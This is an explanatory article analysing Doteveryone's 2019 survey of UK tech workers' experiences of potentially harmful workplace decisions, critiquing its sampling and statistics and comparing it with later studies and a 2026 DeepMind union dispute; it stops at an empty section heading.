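# Doteveryone's 2019 survey of UK tech workers: "People, Power and Technology: The Tech Workers' View"

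## Who commissioned the survey and how it was carried out

The polling company Ipsos MORI surveyed 1,010 people in UK technology roles in early 2019 for Doteveryone, a London think tank. Miller and Coldicutt (2019) published the results that May in *People, Power and Technology: The Tech Workers' View*. Of the respondents, 28% said they had seen decisions at work about a technology that they thought might harm people or society. Of that group, 18% said they had left the company as a result.

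Martha Lane Fox, who co-founded the travel site Lastminute.com, set up Doteveryone. She had proposed it in her 2015 Dimbleby Lecture as an organisation that would put the public at the heart of the debate about digital technology. Catherine Miller led the research with three colleagues and wrote the 2019 report, which Rachel Coldicutt, then chief executive, edited. Doteveryone closed a year later, announcing the closure on 28 May 2020 in *Five years fighting for better tech, for everyone*. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, now keeps the research online.

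The report appeared during the "techlash", the public backlash against large technology companies. Miller and Coldicutt complain that chief executives such as Mark Zuckerberg had done most of the talking while their staff went largely unheard. Most of the exceptions were American. Google employees had successfully petitioned against Project Maven, a contract to supply AI to the US defence department. KQED's *'Time Is Up'* (2018) reports that an estimated 20,000 Google staff walked out in November 2018. Sexual harassment and payoffs to executives prompted the walkout, though the staff's other grievances included military drone work. The only example Miller and Coldicutt could name in Europe was Christopher Wylie, a former employee of Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that had harvested Facebook users' data.

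In 2018, Doteveryone studied the British public, producing one report on how well people understood digital technology and another on what they thought of it. This work found that the public was concerned about technology's effects on society, and Doteveryone followed it up with the survey of tech workers. Doteveryone's *Industry attitudes to responsible technology* explains that the think tank wanted to know whether the people who make technology also worry about its consequences, and what would help them make it responsibly.

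### Was it the first of its kind?

Miller and Coldicutt call their work "the first in-depth research" into the attitudes of people who design and build digital technologies in the UK. Other researchers had asked technologists about ethics before. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, added the subject to its annual survey in January 2018. More than 100,000 people responded, according to Stack Overflow's *The 2018 Developer Survey Results are Live* (2018).

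Computer Weekly's *What would coders do in ethical grey areas?* reports that 58.5% of developers would not write code for unethical purposes, 36.6% said it depended on the purpose and 4.8% said they would. If they found an ethical problem with code, 35.7% would report it only inside the organisation, about 13% would go public and 46.5% said it would depend on the problem. Respondents came from 183 countries, including the UK, and the British respondents may well have outnumbered Doteveryone's whole sample.

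In a smaller experiment published the same year, researchers gave 105 US software developers and 63 graduate students 11 written scenarios, most of them based on real questions from Stack Overflow, and asked how they would respond. Half of the participants first saw the code of ethics of the ACM, a professional body for computing. NC State (2018) reported that seeing the code made no significant difference to their answers.

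Both earlier studies used mostly hypothetical questions. Doteveryone asked designers, product managers and user researchers, as well as programmers, what they had seen at work and what they did about it. Neither earlier study contradicts the claim to be first if that means the first UK survey of such experience across many roles. The term "in-depth" is harder to defend, because the research consisted of a ten-minute online form with a few open questions, and Miller and Coldicutt describe no interviews.

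### The questionnaire and the two samples

Ipsos MORI found its respondents through an online panel. The British Polling Council's *A Quick Guide for Journalists* (2022) describes a panel as people who have already agreed to answer poll questions. According to the technical note, Ipsos' *Technology Professionals Survey*, panel members filled in the questionnaire themselves in about ten minutes. Fieldwork ran from 25 February to 6 March 2019 and produced 1,010 completed surveys. The questions covered how tech workers saw the impacts of their work, how they assessed its consequences, and what kept them from assessing those consequences better.

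For comparison, Ipsos asked 2,234 members of the public some of the same questions from 12 to 15 March. This five-minute online survey was part of the company's omnibus, a regular poll in which several clients buy space.

Ipsos describes the public sample as representative of the UK on age, gender, region and socio-economic classification. But it says only that the distribution of roles and all other demographics in the tech worker sample "fell out naturally", meaning that Ipsos set no quotas for them.

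A quota is a target for how many people of each type to survey, such as a set number of women or under-35s. According to *GSR quota sampling guidance* (Brown, Low and colleagues, 2017), written for government researchers, quotas are meant to control the make-up of the final sample in advance. Without them, the make-up depends on who is on the panel and who responds. If the panel had many IT support staff and few data scientists, the survey sample did too.

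Ipsos gives no reason for the choice, but a likely reason is that quotas have to be based on a known population, and nobody had a ready count of how many people across the whole economy worked in the roles on the government's list.

The mix of respondents affects the overall results because different groups gave very different answers. Among AI workers, 59% reported a potentially harmful decision, compared with 28% of all respondents. Replacing 50 average respondents with 50 AI workers would raise the overall figure by about one and a half points, even though nobody's experience had changed.

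It also complicates comparisons with the public. Miller and Coldicutt say people in tech are significantly more positive about technology than everyone else. They may well be, but part of any gap could come from how Ipsos assembled the two groups. Both samples also leave out people who are not online, which matters little when surveying tech workers but more when surveying the public's feelings about technology.

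### Who counted as a tech worker

For this survey, a tech worker was anyone employed in a role listed in the UK government's Digital, Data and Technology Profession Capability Framework, such as software developer, business analyst or content designer. The civil service wrote the list for its own use because departments had been using many titles for the same job. More than 600 specialists and officials agreed on a common set of 37 roles, according to *Building the first national framework of digital, data and technology job roles* (2017).

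Doteveryone applied its list of occupations to every sector of the economy, so a developer at a supermarket or hospital counts as a tech worker but a lawyer or salesperson at Google does not. The survey still asked about decisions on the marketing of technology as well as its design.

A list of civil service jobs also has gaps when used to represent an industry. In October 2019, seven months after the fieldwork, the framework's team still planned to add cyber security roles and several kinds of systems architect, according to *Making the Digital, Data and Technology Capability Framework more user friendly* (2019). Replying to a comment on that post, the team acknowledged that the list was not comprehensive even for government. How much this affected the survey depends on how strictly Ipsos screened people, since a security specialist may have ticked the nearest listed role.

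A more serious omission was people who had left technology altogether. Someone who quit over a harmful product and retrained as a teacher no longer held a listed role, so they could not be sampled. People who had left a tech job could be included only if they were back in one by early 2019, so the survey will have missed some of the people Doteveryone most wanted to hear from.

### How precise the percentages are

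Polling companies usually attach a margin of error to their results. It is the range within which a result would usually fall if someone drew a fresh random sample of the same size. For a percentage the standard formula is:

margin of error = 1.96 × √(p(1−p)/n)

Here p is the share of people who gave a particular answer, written as a decimal, and n is the base, the number of people who were asked the question. The term p(1−p) measures how divided the answers are and is largest when the split is even. Dividing it by n and taking the square root gives the typical distance between a sample's result and the true figure. Multiplying that distance by 1.96 gives a margin wide enough to cover 95% of possible samples.

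For the survey's main result p is 0.28 and n is 1,010:

- p(1−p) = 0.28 × 0.72 = 0.2016
- 0.2016 ÷ 1,010 ≈ 0.0001996
- √0.0001996 ≈ 0.0141
- 1.96 × 0.0141 ≈ 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points

The range is therefore roughly 25% to 31%. This agrees with an Ipsos MORI table reproduced in Transport Scotland's *Appendix 2*, which gives a margin of about 3 points for a result near 30% from a sample of 1,000. The margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so it doubles when the sample is a quarter of the size. Several of the report's most striking figures are based on far fewer than 1,010 respondents.

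All of this assumes a random sample, in which everyone in the population has a known chance of selection. The formula covers only the error due to chance. It does not account for a panel that tends to attract a certain kind of person, and a bigger sample does not correct that bias. Ipsos' *Three Frequently Asked Questions* gives the standard example of the magazine *Literary Digest*, which analysed millions of postal replies in 1936 and got the US presidential election badly wrong because it had taken its names from lists of telephone and car owners. George Gallup and two rivals predicted the result correctly with small, carefully chosen samples.

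Doteveryone's 1,010 tech workers were not a random sample, so the margin of error of ±2.8 points is best read as a minimum. Brown and colleagues say that confidence intervals do not apply to quota samples, and they are even harder to justify for a sample without quotas. AAPOR, the American pollsters' association, considers it misleading to report a margin of sampling error for an opt-in sample, as Langer (2026) reminded its members.

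Pew Research Center compared six online surveys of American adults, three from opt-in sources and three from panels recruited at random, and reported the result in the title *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels*. Brown and colleagues describe a British case in which researchers adjusted a web-panel survey on sexual behaviour to match a large random survey on characteristics related to the topic. The two surveys still differed significantly on most key measures.

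The 28% in the tech workers' survey could be too high, because people who care about the ethics of their work may have been keener to finish a questionnaire about it. It could also be too low, because people who had seen something bad may have been warier of describing it to a polling company.

There was no obviously better option at a reasonable price, because a random sample needs a list to draw from and no list of everyone in a UK tech role existed. Brown and colleagues accept non-random samples for a "broad brush picture" of attitudes and behaviour, and for groups that no list covers, but they want researchers to write "60 per cent of women surveyed" rather than "60 per cent of women". By that standard, the report's statement that more than a quarter of tech workers in the UK have seen such decisions is too broad, since the 28 per cent figure applies only to those surveyed.

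### Funding, dates and data tables

The report lists three grant funders: the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS); Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency; and Omidyar Network, a philanthropic investor. It adds that funders "do not influence Doteveryone's priorities or policy positions", but this is a general statement about the organisation and does not specify whether any funder saw or commented on the questionnaire.

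Doteveryone's project page gives a different list, which includes DCMS, Innovate UK and BSI, the national standards body, but not Omidyar Network. This may be a slip, or each list may be incomplete. Omidyar Network's *People Power and Technology* promotes the report without mentioning a grant, so it does not settle whether Omidyar Network helped fund it. The discrepancy matters because the report urges businesses to support a standard for responsible innovation that BSI was then drafting. If BSI did help to pay for the research, the report should have said so.

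Ipsos MORI surveyed the tech workers between 25 February and 6 March, according to both the report and Ipsos' technical note. The project page gives 12 to 15 March, which is almost certainly wrong, as those are the dates of the public survey.

Doteveryone also said it had published the full data tables on the code-sharing site GitHub, under a licence that lets anyone reuse them. Its publications are again inconsistent and give three different addresses. The project page calls the folder "PeoplePowerTech-WorkerView", the report uses another path, and the launch post, *Tech workers call time on moving fast and breaking things*, has "WorkersView" with an extra s.

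The tables matter because the report seldom states how many people its percentages are based on. It gives 1,010 for the full sample, 287 for the people who had seen a potentially harmful decision and 53 for the leavers. For AI workers, about whom it makes its most alarming claims, it gives only percentages.

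## What harmful decisions workers had seen

Of the tech workers surveyed, 90% said technology had, on balance, benefited them personally, and 81% said it had benefited society. For the future, 83% expected it to benefit them and 82% expected it to benefit society.

Miller and Coldicutt say the public was significantly less positive, though they write out only the tech workers' percentages. A survey of the public that Doteveryone published in 2020 allows a rough comparison. In that survey, 81% said the internet had made life better for people like them, but only 58% said its effect on society was positive. That is a gap of 23 points, against 9 points for tech workers in 2019. Part of the difference may come from the wording, since the 2020 survey asked about the internet and the 2019 survey asked about technology in general. Doteveryone's 2018 survey of the public had also found people less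 convinced of the benefits to society than of the benefits to themselves.

In the 2019 survey, 80% of tech workers held companies responsible for preventing harm to people and society, and 79% said designers of new technologies should consider the possible consequences. Both statements are easy to agree with because they leave out the time or money this would take.

Respondents also described in their own words the developments that excited and worried them most. AI drew the most enthusiasm. People hoped it would take over mundane tasks, improve medical diagnosis and leave more time to care for relatives. But almost a quarter of tech workers named AI as the most concerning technology of the next decade. One wrote that it was already making many service jobs obsolete, and another feared handing too much power to computers "which can fail or be hacked".

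### Who had seen a potentially harmful decision

In the survey's central question, Doteveryone asked respondents whether they had "experienced a situation at work where decisions were made" that they "felt could have negative consequences for people or society". The decisions could concern "the design, creation or marketing of technology". Of the 1,010 respondents, 287 (28%) said yes.

At least 90 of these 287 people must also have thought that technology had benefited society, because 81% of the sample thought so and fewer than 287 people did not. A worker can believe that technology does good overall and still object to particular product decisions.

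Some groups reported such decisions far more often. Among AI workers, 59% did, as did 43% of people in "emerging tech", a category that Miller and Coldicutt do not define. Among executives and senior managers, 47% did, more than twice the share of people in more junior roles.

If the 47% figure for senior people was more than double the junior figure, the junior figure was below 23.5%. Senior people must then have made up at least about a fifth of the sample to bring the overall result to 28%. That seems a high share for a workforce of developers, analysts and designers, and a survey without quotas can produce this kind of imbalance.

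### The harms they described

Some respondents described careless work. One said a product "was not properly tested and the company was too quick" to release it. Others mentioned weak security or companies that had ignored what consumers needed. One objected to "too much monitoring and spying on people". Another said the company had not properly considered safeguarding, which in Britain usually means protecting children and vulnerable adults from abuse. Respondents also complained about addictive features, job cuts after automation and people talking to each other less.

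These harms vary widely in seriousness. A rushed product may only annoy its users until the next update, while a safeguarding failure can put a child in danger. Job cuts are often the purpose of automation, and an economist might count the same decision as a benefit. "Too much technology less communication between people" sounds more like a complaint about modern life than about any particular decision. Miller and Coldicutt do not say how many people named each harm, so most of the 287 may have been thinking of bugs, or most of surveillance.

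It is also slightly unclear which question these respondents were answering. The caption on the page with their comments gives the question about which developments in the sector worried people most, and the same question appears beside the fears about the next decade. The caption is probably a layout mistake, since the remark about testing clearly describes a real product, but some of the vaguer remarks could be about technology at large.

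### What the 28% measures

The 28% are workers who remembered at least one decision they judged potentially harmful. The harm may not have happened, and their colleagues may have disagreed. Someone who saw one doubtful advertising campaign counts the same as someone who saw a dozen dangerous products. Two people on the same team may have had the same decision in mind, so the figure is a poor guide to how many companies or products were involved.

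The question also set no threshold of severity. *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026), a study of abandoned AI projects, used a stricter test in its survey by asking practitioners to describe cases in which their organisation had kept developing an AI system that they thought it should have abandoned. They also gave details such as the system's purpose, training data and users, so a reader can judge how serious a case was, which is impossible with a yes or no answer.

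Nor did the question set a time limit, so it covered a whole career. This matters most for the senior managers. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that every tech worker has a 2% chance each year of seeing a first potentially harmful decision:

- after 10 years, 1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18% will have seen at least one
- after 30 years, 1 − 0.98³⁰ ≈ 45% will have seen at least one

The second figure is more than twice the first, even though the yearly risk is the same for everyone. Thirty years is a long career even for an executive, so time may not explain the whole gap. Senior people also take part in more decisions, including some that junior staff never hear about. A breakdown by age would help separate these explanations, but Miller and Coldicutt do not give one for this question.

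Career length is a weaker explanation for the AI workers, unless many of them were also senior managers. The report does not say how many were.

AI workers may also have been quicker to notice problems. techUK's *Doteveryone report highlights tech workers ethical awareness* (2019) quotes its deputy chief executive, Antony Walker, who thought the results suggested "a high level of ethical awareness amongst many tech workers". That reading is reasonable, though it is also convenient for a trade association that represents technology companies. In early 2019 AI workers had just seen the public dispute over Project Maven, and people who have been thinking about ethics will recognise more decisions as doubtful. The survey cannot show how much of the 59% came from greater awareness and how much from worse decisions.

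### How many AI workers answered?

The report doesn't state how many AI workers were surveyed, but its other figures set an upper limit. According to Miller and Coldicutt, 16% of AI workers were leavers, and the survey found only 53 leavers in total. If all 53 worked in AI, the survey included about 331 AI workers (53 ÷ 0.16), or at most about 340 allowing for rounding. The real number was probably well below that, since some of the leavers must have worked on other things.

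A base of 100 is a reasonable illustration. Ipsos MORI's *Perceptions of technology* (2020), a set of data tables from another survey, uses 100 as its mark for a small base and 30 as its minimum. With 100 AI workers, the usual formula gives:

1.96 × √(0.59 × 0.41 / 100) ≈ 0.096, or 9.6 percentage points

The range would then be about 49% to 69%. The size of the AI group also affects the survey's findings about everyone else, because if more of the 287 people worked in AI, fewer worked in other fields.

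| AI workers in the sample | Margin of error on 59% | AI workers who had seen a potentially harmful decision | Share of all other respondents who had |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.6 points | 59 | 25% |
| 200 | ±6.8 points | 118 | 21% |
| 340 (upper limit) | ±5.2 points | 201 | 13% |

The published percentages fit two very different findings. If the number of AI workers was at its upper limit, they would account for most of the potentially harmful decisions in the survey, and the problem would look fairly uncommon elsewhere. If there were 100 AI workers, the problem would be spread across the whole technology workforce.

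Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap between 59% of AI workers and 28% of workers overall. Even with only 30 AI workers, the margin of error would put their figure between roughly 41% and 77%, still above 28%. The exact figure is less certain, and "almost two-thirds" overstates it, since 59% is closer to three-fifths. Like the other margins of error, this one assumes a random sample, which the survey did not have.

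### From seeing a decision to working on a product

In the main text, Miller and Coldicutt correctly say that 59% of AI workers had experienced "this kind of situation". But on a separate page about AI, they say that 59% "have experience of working on products that they felt might be harmful". The web version of the report has the accurate wording and omits the AI page.

An AI worker could have answered yes without having worked on a harmful product, for example after hearing about another team's marketing plan or objecting to a feature that the company then dropped. The decision also might not have involved AI, because the question covered earlier jobs. Someone who saw a bank release an insecure app in 2010 and moved into machine learning in 2017 would be part of the 59% who answered yes.

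Doteveryone used the stronger version in its launch post, adding that such issues were "much more common in the Artificial Intelligence sector". Sam Shead's article in Forbes then repeated Miller and Coldicutt's sentence about working on products almost word for word, under the headline "U.K. Tech Staff Quit Over Work On 'Harmful' AI Projects". The headline was about AI projects that staff had worked on, whereas the survey finding was about decisions they had seen at some point in their careers.

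*Tech staff quit over fear of social consequences*, in the financial technology publication FStech, avoided this mistake and said that 59% of AI workers "have seen potentially harmful product decisions". It also said that a "rising number" of employees were concerned, but a single survey cannot show a rise.

### A later survey in Silicon Valley

*A New Digital Divide?* (Miklian and Hoelscher, 2025) reports a survey of 421 software developers in Silicon Valley and the wider San Francisco Bay Area. The polling firm RIWI ran the survey by smartphone in mid-2024. About 78% of respondents were men, the median age was around 30, and 60% worked for companies with more than 1,000 employees.

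Some of the results look much worse than Doteveryone's. Over half of the developers had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company, and about 80% agreed that software developers face ethical issues in their work. Seventy-eight percent agreed that technology creators can unintentionally undermine democratic ideals such as fair elections and civil liberties, and about half of those people, roughly 39% of the whole sample, saw unintended harm from their own company's products. But 64% thought digital technology could strengthen democratic participation, so these developers were both optimistic and worried, much as the British tech workers had been.

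A stricter question produced very different answers. Only 11% of developers at large firms said their product was having a net negative impact on society, compared with 38% at small start-ups. The start-up figure comes from about 63 people, so its margin of error would be around 12 points even in a random sample. Still, the low figure at large firms suggests how much lower Doteveryone's 28% might have been if it had counted only harms above a certain severity.

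Miklian and Hoelscher write that many developers have felt pressure to act against their social values, and their questionnaire asked whether an employer had ever pressured them to build something that might restrict people's rights. The article gives no percentage for that question. It instead reports answers to a hypothetical question about what developers would do if they felt pressure to restrict people's freedoms, for example by creating a security feature that could be used for surveillance. 74% said they would still build it, and 26% said they would refuse or escalate the issue. The article also refers to the 80% as a rate of "ethical dilemmas", although the statement was about software developers in general. This presents an opinion about the profession as personal experience, much as Doteveryone's report presents seeing a decision as working on a product.

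The rise from 28% in 2019 to "over half" in 2024 doesn't show that the industry got worse, because the first figure comes from people in many technology roles across the UK economy and the second from developers in one part of California. Doteveryone's question also covered anybody's decision at any employer the respondent had ever had, while the regret question covered only the respondent's own projects at one company. All else being equal, fewer people should have said yes to the narrower question, but a larger share did. This may be because regret is easier to admit to, or because Bay Area developers had more to regret.

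Measuring a trend would require asking a similar group of UK tech workers Doteveryone's question again. Miklian and Hoelscher describe their results as exploratory because their sample was not random and some people may have given the answers they thought would look best. They provide the full questionnaire only on request.

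## How workers raised concerns, and how many left

Ipsos MORI asked the 287 people who had seen a potentially harmful decision what they had done about it. Only 10% had done nothing, according to Miller and Coldicutt, who publish percentages that convert to roughly these numbers:

| Action | Share of the 287 | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Raised it with colleagues | 51% | 146 |
| Raised it with a manager or HR | 47% | 135 |
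| Reported it to an external body | 29% | 83 |
| Left the company | 18% | 53 |
| Did nothing | 10% | 29 |

The shares add up to 155% because people could report more than one action. The question also referred to "the occasion(s) you have just mentioned", so one person's answers could cover several employers and many years. Someone who complained to a colleague in 2008 and resigned from a different company over an unrelated concern in 2017 would appear in two rows. The table therefore doesn't show how many people went to a manager before going outside the company, or how many took any other action before they quit.

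Workers also counted as having acted if they did as little as tell a colleague over lunch. The finding that 10% did nothing may therefore be compatible with Miklian and Hoelscher's finding that most developers would give in to pressure to restrict people's freedoms. A developer who complains to a teammate and then builds the feature anyway fits both results.

### How many people left

The report's figures for departures come from three divisions:

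- 287 ÷ 1,010 ≈ 28% of tech workers had seen a potentially harmful decision
- 53 ÷ 287 ≈ 18% of those people had left a company because of one
- 53 ÷ 1,010 ≈ 5% of all tech workers had therefore left a company for this reason at some point

The usual formula gives a margin of error of about ±4.5 points on the 18% (roughly 14% to 23%) and ±1.4 points on the 5% (roughly 4% to 7%). Both ranges assume a random sample, which is generous.

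Among AI workers, 59% had seen a potentially harmful decision and 27% of those had left, so about 16% of all AI workers had left after seeing one (0.59 × 0.27 ≈ 0.16). That is about three times the figure for tech workers as a whole. Most of the difference is because AI workers were twice as likely to have seen such a decision. Those who had seen one were also one and a half times as likely to leave as tech workers overall who had.

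The evidence that AI workers are more likely to quit is weaker than the evidence that they see more to object to. If the sample included 100 AI workers, 59 would have seen such a decision and about 16 of those, or 27%, would have left. The margin of error would be about 11 points, giving a range of 16% to 38%, which includes the overall figure of 18%. With 200 AI workers, the range would be 19% to 35%, just above the overall figure.

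Senior managers also left more often than average. Of those who had seen a potentially harmful decision, 26% had left, which is 12% of all senior managers. They made up a large share of the sample, so they were probably close to half of the 53 people who left. Their long careers may again explain some of this. Senior people are also more likely to have savings and contacts that make resigning easier.

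Packt Hub, a news site run by a publisher of programming books, wrongly reported that 18% of respondents, or about 182 people, had left their jobs over ethical concerns. The correct number was 53. It made the same mistake with AI workers, reporting 27% instead of 16%.

Miller and Coldicutt's wording made Packt Hub's error easy to make. They correctly describe the 18% as a share of people who had experienced such decisions, but then add in a second sentence that this "is true for 27% of people working in AI". Read alone, the second sentence means what Packt Hub took it to mean.

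### Whether reporting a concern worked

Miller and Coldicutt report that 79% of people who raised a concern inside or outside the company had it satisfactorily resolved, as did 93% of AI workers who raised one. They take this as a sign that internal processes often work where they exist, although the 79% includes people who went to an external body.

"People, Power and Technology: The Tech Workers' View" does not say how many people answered the question. If everyone who took any action counted as having reported a concern, about 258 people answered. If only people who went to a manager, HR or an external body counted, the number could have been as low as 135. Depending on which total is right, between 28 and 54 people would have had a concern that nobody resolved to their satisfaction.

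The 93% resolution rate is hard to reconcile with the 27% of affected AI workers who left. Even if every affected AI worker had reported a concern, only 7% of them could have had one that was still unresolved. So at least about three-quarters of those who left (20 of the 27 percentage points) must either never have reported their concern or have said it was resolved.

Some may have quit without complaining because they expected nothing to come of it. Others may have had a concern resolved at one company and left another over a different concern. Some may have counted leaving itself as the satisfactory resolution, and others may have stopped trusting an employer that fixed the product only after a fight. The published results cannot distinguish between these explanations, and an employer would draw a different lesson from each.

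Doteveryone claimed in its launch post that satisfactory outcomes had prevented "costly and disruptive job losses". To support that, it would at least need to show that people whose concerns were resolved left less often than people whose concerns were not, but Miller and Coldicutt do not publish that comparison. Even that comparison would not by itself show that resolving concerns prevented resignations, because small problems are easier to fix and less likely to make anyone resign.

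"Satisfactorily" is also the worker's own judgement. A manager with a good explanation could have satisfied someone without changing the product at all.

### What stops engineers from resolving a concern

Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) give a much less positive account in *It's about power*. In 2022 they surveyed 115 software engineers who described ethical concerns about their work, and interviewed 21 of them. About 60% of the survey respondents lived in North America and 30% in Europe.

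What happened to a concern depended heavily on how much of the business it called into question. One engineer noticed an error in a safety simulation for construction cranes, and the company investigated eagerly because there had been several high-profile crane accidents. Another worked for a payday lender and thought the lending itself was wrong. He said that raising this would have meant asking the founders to shut down the business.

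Doteveryone's respondents mentioned poor testing as well as surveillance. A 79% success rate is believable if most of the concerns they reported were more like the crane error than the payday loans, but Miller and Coldicutt do not break the result down by type of harm.

Proposing a technical solution did not always resolve a worker's concern. A client told one interviewee to build a feature that rounded the coordinates of properties, which could have wrongly denied people flood insurance. He suggested flagging homes near a boundary for a further check. The client told him she didn't care, his manager threatened to fire him, and he quit.

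Engineers had more success when they could present an ethical problem as a business problem. One researcher was worried about software that identifies people from their faces. He persuaded managers to settle for software that checks whether two pictures show the same person, arguing that the team was too short-staffed for the harder project.

Whether many people could risk a confrontation depended on their finances. Respondents mentioned dependants, debts and savings, and one interviewee no longer needed the salary after receiving life insurance money when their father died. Immigration status also mattered, because people on American H-1B work visas who lose their jobs have to find another quickly or leave the country, so they may take whatever work is available.

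Resigning was usually a last resort, and it often changed little because the company could hire somebody else. One respondent who had turned down a contract thought it might have been more ethical to accept it and do the work badly. But one contractor heard that the client had cancelled the project after he resigned, and another interviewee thought a model would never be used because nobody remaining on the team could deploy it.

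Widder and colleagues recruited participants through Twitter, programming forums, Stack Overflow's blog and a developer meetup. People with a bad experience had more reason to volunteer, and the researchers say their results cannot show how common any concern is. The study helps explain why complaints fail, but it does not show that Doteveryone's 79% figure is wrong.

### Did 29% really go to an external body?

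The 29% who reported a concern outside the company are about 83 people, or 8% of everyone Doteveryone surveyed. That seems high for a step that can put a career at risk. Only one of the engineers Widder and colleagues interviewed had planned to go to law enforcement. He collected documents to take to the FBI but didn't go.

A private report to a regulator leaves no public trace, though. Respondents may also have taken "external body" to mean a trade union, a professional association, an outside auditor or, for contractors, the client. Since May 2018, data protection law had also required companies to notify the regulator of serious data breaches, so an employee who filed such a notice as a routine part of the job could reasonably have ticked the box.

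Careless answers may also have inflated the figures for less common actions, because people who click through an online questionnaire without reading it add proportionally more to an uncommon answer than to a common one. If 30 of the 287 had ticked every action, they would make up more than a third of the 83 who said they went to an external body.

Miller and Coldicutt give no examples of these bodies and do not say what happened after the reports. The result is too vague to support a claim that 29% of affected workers were whistleblowers.

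### What a departure costs an employer

Miller and Coldicutt make a business case for listening to staff, saying that each lost tech worker costs a company over £30,000. The figure comes from a 2014 estimate by the consultancy Oxford Economics, an average for employees earning at least £25,000 in retail, law, accountancy, media and advertising, and IT and technology. The recruiter ITR Partners quotes £31,808 for IT and technology alone, so the average was about right for the sector, though it was five years old by 2019.

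About four-fifths of the £30,000 is output that the employer loses while a replacement learns the job. The rest covers advertising, agency fees, temporary staff and interviews. The cost depends greatly on who fills the vacancy. An IT or technology company lost the equivalent of about six weeks' output when it hired someone from the same sector, but 21 weeks' when it hired a new graduate.

The estimate is for replacing any employee, whatever their reason for leaving. To work out what ethical objections cost, an employer would also need to know how many people leave over them each year. The survey doesn't provide that, because its 5% figure covers people's whole careers up to 2019.

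If respondents had worked in technology for ten years on average and each leaver had left only once, the annual rate would be about 0.5%. A company with 1,000 tech workers would then lose around five people a year over potentially harmful decisions, at a cost of roughly £150,000. Mistaking the 5% for an annual rate would raise those figures to 50 people and £1.5 million.

Miller and Coldicutt also say that these departures are making the UK's shortage of tech workers worse. But the survey excluded anyone who had quit technology for good, so all 53 people who had left their employers were still in the technology workforce or had returned to it.

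As evidence for the shortage, Miller and Coldicutt cite the 2019 salary guide from the recruitment company Hays for the claim that 93% of employers had struggled to recruit for tech roles in the past year. In the foreword, Martha Lane Fox changes this to 93% of "UK tech businesses", a different group, since banks and hospitals hire developers too. Hays has an interest in the subject because it earns its money by filling vacancies. In any case, difficulty in hiring doesn't show why people leave, only that their departure is inconvenient.

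### Google DeepMind in 2026

A recent dispute at Google DeepMind, Google's London-based AI laboratory, involved both internal protest and resignation. In late April 2026, Google agreed to let the US defence department use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". More than 600 Google employees signed an open letter against the deal, according to *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026).

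The researcher Alex Turner had spent months trying to prevent such a deal. On his blog, turntrout, he says more than 250 DeepMind employees signed his petition to Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist. He also wrote a 25-page proposal with contract language and ways to oversee military use. When he messaged Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, Hassabis told him to send the proposal to two senior policy staff.

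Turner wrote in Transformer that the senior staff never got back to him, and that he learned of the deal late one night from a group chat. By his own account, he organised colleagues, went to management, lobbied an outside association for ethical AI and finally resigned, so he could have ticked four of the five boxes in Doteveryone's survey question.

Other staff turned to trade unions, which only two of Widder and colleagues' participants had mentioned. In May, DeepMind's members of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) voted on a bid for recognition, and 98% of those who voted backed it. Nolan's headline refers to DeepMind workers, but her article explains that the wider staff had not voted. As with Packt Hub's 18%, a reader could easily mistake a share of a smaller group for a share of everyone.

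The workers wanted Google to restore its pledge not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. They also asked for an independent ethics body and an individual right to refuse projects on moral grounds. Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but offered talks through a public mediation body, as Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026) reported.

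After the talks failed to settle the matter, the CWU and another union, Unite, asked the Central Arbitration Committee, which rules on such disputes, on 12 November to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) quotes a CWU officer who said managers had treated the talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". A company spokesperson said DeepMind had acted in good faith and listened to both supporters and opponents of the union.

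People kept leaving in the meantime. In October, Biddle (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had been part of the union campaign, had resigned over military contracts. She also made public a clause in her contract that barred staff for life from disparaging DeepMind. The company is now considering changing it, according to Steinhorn (2026) in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*.

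Steinhorn argues that DeepMind would struggle to replace its researchers, which gives them more power than most of the engineers in Widder and colleagues' study. That power had not stopped the Pentagon deal. At the start of December, the ballot had not yet taken place. If the union wins, it will represent about 1,200 London staff. DeepMind's legal position is that the union could negotiate only over matters such as holiday pay and hours, which would exclude the military contracts that started the campaign.

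## What guidance and regulation workers wanted

Doteveryone also asked all 1,010 respondents where they had turned when they wanted to assess a technology's possible consequences. The most common answer was their own moral compass. According to Packt Hub, the next most common were internet searches (38%), colleagues (35%), company policy (29%) and industry standards (27%).

Miller and Coldicutt conclude that tech workers mostly settle these questions informally. That seems right, though only nine percentage points separate the internet from company policy. Respondents could also choose several sources, and almost anyone answering a survey about ethics will say they consulted their conscience.

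The figures do not show why so few people had used a company policy. Some employers probably had no policy, while others may have had one that nobody had read or that did not help. An employer would need to know which of these applied before trying to fix the problem.

### More time and practical help

Of the tech workers surveyed, 63% wanted more opportunity to assess the impact of their products. The figure was 74% among senior managers, 76% in emerging tech and 81% among AI workers. But FStech reported that respondents ranked anticipating consequences as the lowest priority in their work, behind goals such as developing products and keeping up with competitors. This low ranking is compatible with 79% saying that designers should consider consequences, since people often have no time set aside for things they think are important.

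Support for practical help was even higher, with 78% saying they would like methods, workshops and resources for building technology with its consequences in mind. The same share "would be interested in" a single framework for governing innovation. The report words this more strongly elsewhere, saying in its recommendations that these workers "would like" such a framework and in its executive summary that they "favour" it. Being interested in a framework is a weaker commitment than favouring it, especially when BSI, the standards body, had not finished writing it.

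Respondents could also say yes to free help without giving anything up. The published results do not show how many would have given up a day's work to attend a workshop, or accepted a later release date.

Doteveryone had its own interest in the answer. On 31 January 2019, less than four weeks before the fieldwork began, it launched TechTransformed, a set of resources it said would help businesses "build technology with care for its impact on people and society". The survey then asked workers whether they wanted something very similar. Miller and Coldicutt do not mention the connection. The think tank gave away its main manual, so money was probably not the motive, but the 78% figure also served as market research for its own product.

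### What got in the way

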